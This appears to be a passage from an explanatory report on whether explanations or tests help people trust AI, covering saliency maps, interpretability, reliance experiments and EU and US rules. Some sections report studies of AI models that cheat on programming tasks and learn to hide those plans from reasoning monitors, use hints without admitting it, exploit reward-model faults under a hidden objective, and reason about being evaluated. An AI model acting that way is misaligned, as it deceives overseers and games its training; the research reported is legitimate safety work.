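|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw saliency maps or concept scores without a warning rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, so these explanations had some effect. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues found that no unwarned group conclusively rejected the flawed model. Only people given both a warning and concept scores did. Concept scores can reveal that a model relies on a tag only if someone has already included tags among the concepts.

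Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations may contain information people can't see. For each of several artificial cues, they trained 100 flawed networks and 100 sound ones on pictures of simple shapes, then trained another program to identify which networks were flawed from their explanations. When the cue was a small square in the corner, the program was right about 80 per cent of the time using saliency maps and 89 per cent using influential training pictures, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

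That result helps explain why people did badly, but it doesn't solve their problem. The program learned from explanations labelled as coming from flawed or sound networks, and the researchers could label them only because they had planted the cue. A hospital that doesn't suspect its network of using a shortcut has no such labels. Grouping similar maps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, is more promising because it requires no labels.

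### Explanations for individual patients

Doctors rarely have time to study thousands of maps and would usually see only one, next to the scan of the patient they are treating. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that existing methods are unlikely to give doctors what they want in that situation. If a map highlights part of a lung on a scan that the network has classified as pneumonia, the doctor still doesn't know whether the network responded to fluid, the outline of the heart or something about the image that no radiologist would consider. She is likely to assume it responded to whatever she would have looked for herself.

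Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous validation instead, both at the hospital where a system was developed and elsewhere, and caution against requiring medical AI to be explainable. Their argument is strongest against using a map to decide whether one diagnosis is right, and weaker against developers who use many maps to look for shortcuts and then test what they find. Validation at a second hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too, such as detecting a chest tube.

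A later comparison supports their doubts about individual scans. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* describes how Adriel Saporta, Matthew Lungren, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues tested seven saliency methods on ten conditions that doctors often diagnose from chest X-rays. The resulting heat maps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating the signs of disease. Some clinics already used such maps to check the quality of their AI systems, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*.

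The comparison does not show whether the map or the network caused the misses. If a network diagnoses a collapsed lung from the chest tube, a faithful map should highlight the tube, and will score badly against a radiologist's outline of the lung. But in either case, a doctor can't use the map as a guide to the disease. *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, a review of systems for finding cancer of the gullet, recommends comparing maps with experts' markings, checking that they stay stable when the image changes slightly, and never using them in place of trials with patients.

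### Looking inside the network

LIME and saliency maps relate a model's output to its input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead try to identify what a network's internal parts represent and how they combine to produce an answer. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns of activity spread across many neurons, which they call features.

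A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of features:

activity ≈ (strength₁ × feature₁) + (strength₂ × feature₂) + …

Its training penalises both reconstruction errors and the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas". They then change the feature's strength to see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

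In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used related methods to study how one of its models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas that were active between the prompt and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a saliency map provides, since the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

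Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much stronger claim for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He set the company the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. Achieving this would answer the main objection to tests, that they miss problems nobody has thought of. But it is still a goal, set by a company that invests heavily in the research.

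A month earlier, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a language model's internal activity. A simple weighted sum of the raw activity worked better than one built from a sparse autoencoder's features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

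The DeepMind researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it, so a simpler method could learn the distinction directly. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) that the tool is better suited to exploration. If they are right, the negative result doesn't show whether it can find a failure nobody suspected. In a fair test of that, the searchers must not know the fault in advance.

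### Four teams and a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a trial in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of people and can have exploitable faults. The researchers trained a language model on documents describing invented faults of this kind, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others without being trained to, so it seemed to have acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned would score highly with reward models.

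Four teams then looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing what the researchers had done to it. Three teams had its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model requests and read its replies, did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data.

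This is more relevant to the dispute between explanations and tests than the study of dog breeds, because the searchers didn't know what the fault was and no visible tag revealed it. It suggests that access to a model's insides and history can show what questioning the model does not. But only one team had restricted access, and a more skilful one might have succeeded. The design also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which contained documents describing the faults the model exploited. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents.

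The experiment also doesn't give a detection rate. The researchers planted one objective and knew when a team had found it. Auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model need to know how often their methods miss a fault. Measuring that requires many models with different planted faults, just as testing a scan classifier requires many scans.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives users an explanation without special tools, but that explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined how a model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the total while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the units and carried the one. Like the shoppers who denied that a stocking's position had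 affected them, it gave a plausible account that did not match the process.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask it the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that models often used such hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. An explanation that omits the expert's remark may still contain only true statements about the question, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the omission.

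Written reasoning is more dependable when a model needs it to do the task. A model can adopt a suggested answer without writing anything down, but it may be unable to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. METR found in 2025 that when using a hint required complicated steps, the steps nearly always appeared in the reasoning. The evidence so far therefore supports reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but not concluding that there is no trouble when no signs appear. METR's observation, described earlier, that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment would not have come from a test score.

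Developers can lose the evidence in a model's written reasoning by training on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's reasoning often revealed plans to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it could learn to leave them out and keep cheating.

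## How knowing when a system fails changes trust in it

A developer who finds a fault in a model can try to repair it, but a doctor or loan officer usually has to take the model as it is and decide whether to accept each answer. To trust it appropriately, which means relying on it only when it is likely to be right, they need to know something about where it fails. They could learn this from either tests or explanations.

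### When overriding a model pays

Suppose a doctor works through 1,000 scans with a model's help. The model reads 96 per cent of the 800 common scans correctly, but only 66 per cent of the other 200, which are of a kind known to be hard for it, such as scans from an old machine. Without the model, the doctor reads 85 per cent of each kind correctly.

| What the doctor does | Common scans right | Hard scans right | Overall |
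|---|---|---|---|
| Decides every case alone | 680 | 170 | 85% |
| Always follows the model | 768 | 132 | 90% |
| Overrides it on a random 200 scans | about 750 | about 140 | 89% |
| Overrides it on the 200 hard scans | 768 | 170 | 93.8% |

Each hard scan she takes over adds 0.19 correct answers on average (0.85 − 0.66), and each common one costs 0.11 (0.96 − 0.85):

change in correct answers = 0.19 × hard scans overridden − 0.11 × common scans overridden

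If she overrides the model on 200 random scans, about 40 will be hard and 160 common. She gains about 7.6 correct answers on the hard scans and loses about 17.6 on the common ones, a net loss of about 10. General wariness of the model therefore makes her results worse. But she doesn't have to recognise hard scans perfectly to benefit from overriding it. If she spots 160 hard scans and mistakes 80 common ones for hard, she gains about 22 correct answers overall.

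The arithmetic is the same whether she learned about the old machine from a test record or from an explanation, but it depends on her own skill. If she were right about only 60 per cent of the hard scans, taking them over would result in 12 fewer correct answers, so she needs to know her own accuracy on them as well as the model's.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, define over-reliance as accepting an incorrect answer and under-reliance as rejecting a correct one. Even the best policy in the table involves some of each. The doctor accepts 32 wrong answers on common scans and rejects 132 right ones on hard scans, because she knows only which answers are likely to be wrong.

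### Learning the failures from experience

Users often have no such table and have to discover a system's weak spots by working with it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well people do this with a simple online game. Objects came down an assembly line, and a system called Marvin recommended whether to label each one defective. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a button that supplied the right answer but earned nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays only when

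4p − 16(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.8

The researchers chose the rule for defects at random, so players could not judge the objects themselves and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed. In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One player learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and made several more mistakes before realising that colour was irrelevant.

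Players earned more when a single description, such as red squares, covered all the errors than when they had to learn two. They generally earned less when the objects had more features. They also coped, with more difficulty, when Marvin failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects that fitted the description. But when it failed on 85 per cent of those objects and 15 per cent of all the others, the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half.

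The best rule in that last version was still to override Marvin on the described objects and accept it elsewhere, where accepting earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). A player told this rule could have used it from the first round, which is a good argument for giving users test results instead of leaving them to work out the pattern. The experiment probably overstates how well ordinary users would do, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the 25 people they hired for each version.

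*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers test a system on groups of similar cases and tell users how it performs on each group.

Knowing when a system fails can also help people prevent the failure. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study from DARPA's XAI programme in which researchers sabotaged systems that played a strategy game. One system stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this could switch the system off at those moments, or lure the enemy out of the corner so that the system kept working. Those players may have been more skilful to begin with, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of the knowledge.

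Users' knowledge of when a system fails can go out of date. Bansal and colleagues report that, in their earlier work, replacing a system with a more accurate one made people and system perform worse together, because the new system failed on different cases. Suppose an update raises the overall accuracy of the doctor's model from 90 to 92 per cent, with 91 per cent on common scans and 96 per cent on hard ones. If nobody tells her, she will keep overriding it on the hard scans, and her accuracy with the model will fall from 93.8 to 89.8 per cent.

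### Explanations that persuade

If each answer came with an explanation, the doctor might not need to learn any pattern. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. Earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions, but the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, who would have done even better by always agreeing with it. The researchers therefore chose tasks and questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test.

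Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews this was usually highlighted words chosen by LIME, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89 per cent of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88 per cent of the time. No form of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score alone on any of the three tasks.

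Two effects roughly cancelled out in the totals. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so they became more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the logic questions, this happened because one of the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, so participants couldn't judge whether the AI had chosen correctly by whether it gave a reasonable argument.

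Book reviews were an exception. Explanations made people about 5 per cent more accurate on the reviews the AI got wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught participants to rely on the AI less. The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one.

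Understanding more about how a system works does not reliably make people more careful either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Those whose instructions had helped them better understand how the assistant worked found it more usable and left more errors in their letters. The trial is small, but it is some evidence that understanding alone does not produce appropriate trust.

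### The Oregon State studies

The Oregon State team in DARPA's programme asked people when they would let an AI play a strategy game for them. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues describe how the results changed the team's idea of what an explanation is for.

In the first study, 124 people watched an AI-controlled tank make 14 decisions about which part of a map to attack. The researchers divided them into four groups. One saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the rewards the AI predicted for each choice, and one saw both. Participants predicted each decision before seeing it, and at the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

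Only the group given both kinds of explanation described the AI significantly better than the group given none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's next move more than the maps did, but in every group success varied greatly from one decision to the next. No group showed signs of improving with practice. A person may therefore describe a system well and still be poor at predicting what it will do, which is the skill that appropriate trust requires.

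The researchers then built an AI that planned by looking ahead, and showed people the tree of possible moves it had considered. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the whole tree made 48 comments on the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw only the tree's first level. The groups were small, and more comments need not mean better judgement.

The clearest improvement came from giving people a routine for using the explanations, adapted from the after-action review that the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen over the next few rounds, watched what did happen, and then used the explanation to say why. In the final experiment, everyone had the same explanations and looked for ten flaws in the AI's reasoning, but only some followed the routine. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports,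 compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct.

Dodge and colleagues concluded that using an explanation is a kind of learning, and that people learn better with a structure. But no group in the experiment followed the routine without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. The routine may have helped on its own, because predicting what a system will do and then checking is a way of testing it.

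### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues think people often accept a wrong answer because checking it takes too much effort. If reading an explanation is as much work as doing the task, many people won't bother with either. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer much easier than doing the task.

The researchers tested the idea by asking participants which of four exits a path through a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

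In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route made no clear difference on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. On mazes of 50 by 50 it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Later experiments varied the effort and the reward:

- Written directions ("left, up, right") worked worse than the highlighted route and no better than the bare suggestion.
- When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.
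- People relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

These results are good evidence that over-reliance is not inevitable, and they show that explanations prevent it when they are easy to test. A route that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, however the AI found it, but a highlighted patch on a lung image does not prove that a diagnosis is right. The maze route is like a computer program that comes with tests, or a legal claim with a citation the reader can look up. In such cases, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning.

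### Combining people and AI

Single experiments can mislead, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 of them in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, all measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the typical spread of individual results.

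| Comparison | Average difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

Across the pooled studies, people generally did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. For example, one study used an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time on two tasks, and some participants were told how accurate it was on the type of case in front of them. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than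 either alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This fits the calculation for the scans, where the doctor improved on the model's results only because she was better than the model on the cases she took over. A person who is worse than the model on every kind of case can't improve on it by choosing which kinds to override.

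Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference in the pooled results. This seriously weakens the claim that explanations generally produce appropriate trust, but explanations may still help in particular uses. The comparison was mostly between experiments that also differed in other ways, and it combined explanations that were easy to check with ones that weren't. The studies also predate most research on conversational AI, and about 85 per cent of the results concerned choices from a fixed list. When people created open-ended work, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (+0.19) but too uncertain to establish a gain.

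In a trial reported in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 Americans a generative AI tool making ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complicated. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward for a correct diagram.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected to succeed as often as the tool had in the demonstration should have bid up to 45 cents after one failure and 25 after five. So the bids fell by 6 cents while the tool's apparent value fell by 20. The comparison is rough because participants had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their ability to do so.

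The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on complicated ones, since a person who can draw a complicated diagram can normally draw a simple one. But the average bids differed by only about a cent, which could easily be chance. People may not mind an AI whose failures are unlike their own, provided they can learn the pattern. However, the average bid measures overall trust in the tool, and whether that trust is appropriate depends on whether people would pay more to use it on the diagrams it could draw.

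### What a confidence score can replace

Some failures have no pattern that a user could recognize. The doctor's 200 hard scans might look just like the other 800. A confidence score can still help if the model gives lower scores to the cases it tends to get wrong, because the doctor can then decide those herself without knowing what they have in common.

A score is calibrated if it matches the model's success rate, so that the model is correct in about 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 90 per cent. Neural networks are often badly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores for the reviews, using data set aside for this.

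On each set of 50 reviews, the model was right about 24 of the 25 on which it was more confident and 18 of the other 25. A person who is right about 82 per cent of the reviews in each half could follow the model on the more confident half, use her own judgement on the other, and expect to get 44.5 of the 50 right, or 89 per cent. Participants achieved the same accuracy on the beer reviews, though they need not have used this rule. For deciding which answers to accept, the confidence score did as well as the explanations.

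It could not help much with the eighth mistake. In the half of cases where the model is confident, it is right 96 per cent of the time and the person 82 per cent. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model is right about five times out of six when they disagree. A person who overrides it whenever she disagrees will then introduce several mistakes for each one she corrects.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model's scores useful. The doctor's model is right on 90 per cent of all scans, so it would be calibrated if it gave every scan a score of 90 per cent, but those scores wouldn't help her tell which answers to doubt. If it gave 96 per cent to common scans and 66 per cent to hard ones, it would also be calibrated, and she could get the full benefit of knowing which scans are hard. Testers therefore also have to check that the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

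Calibration also holds only for cases like those used to measure it. The network that relied on one hospital's mark could have been well calibrated there, reporting 95 per cent confidence in its answers and being right 95 per cent of the time. At the new hospital it would still report 95 per cent confidence but be right half the time. A description of the failure ("it reads the mark") would have warned the new hospital before it bought the network and shown the developers what to repair, just as the players who understood the sabotaged system knew how to keep it working.

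### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people for credit. Several of these duties concern what users should know about failures.

| Provision | What it requires | Tests or explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Instructions that state the system's tested accuracy and the known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it or create risks | Tests |
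| Article 13 | Enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and, where applicable, details of any features that help explain it | Explanations |
| Article 14 | Human overseers who can understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override it | Both |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | Tests |
| Article 86 | For people seriously affected by certain decisions, a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanations |

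The instructions required by Article 13 come closest to what the doctor needs. But a warning that accuracy "may be lower on older scanners" would not tell her whether to override the model. To decide, she needs to know that the model's accuracy on those scanners is 66 per cent, compared with her own 85. The article requires separate results for particular groups of people where appropriate, but does not specifically require them for each type of scanner.

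Article 86 applies to people like the woman whose bank refused her a loan. It entitles her to have the bank explain its decision, but not every calculation in the model.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's proposal for the amendment did not change that date, so the right may already be in force. However, it would be hard to use while the rules that define a high-risk system have yet to take effect.

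In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies mainly on tests. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, it recommends that makers report performance for relevant patient groups and tell users about known limitations. Under separate guidance on planned updates, a maker can get specified changes authorised in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This partly solves the problem of updates, but a new version can pass every test and still fail in places its users don't expect.

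American law gives explanation a larger role in deciding which software the FDA regulates as a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to doctors can be exempt if, among other conditions, the doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on it. This is similar to what worked in the mazes, where people could check the answer for themselves. Software that analyses medical images cannot use the exemption, so the maker of a scan classifier cannot avoid FDA regulation by adding an explanation. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026.
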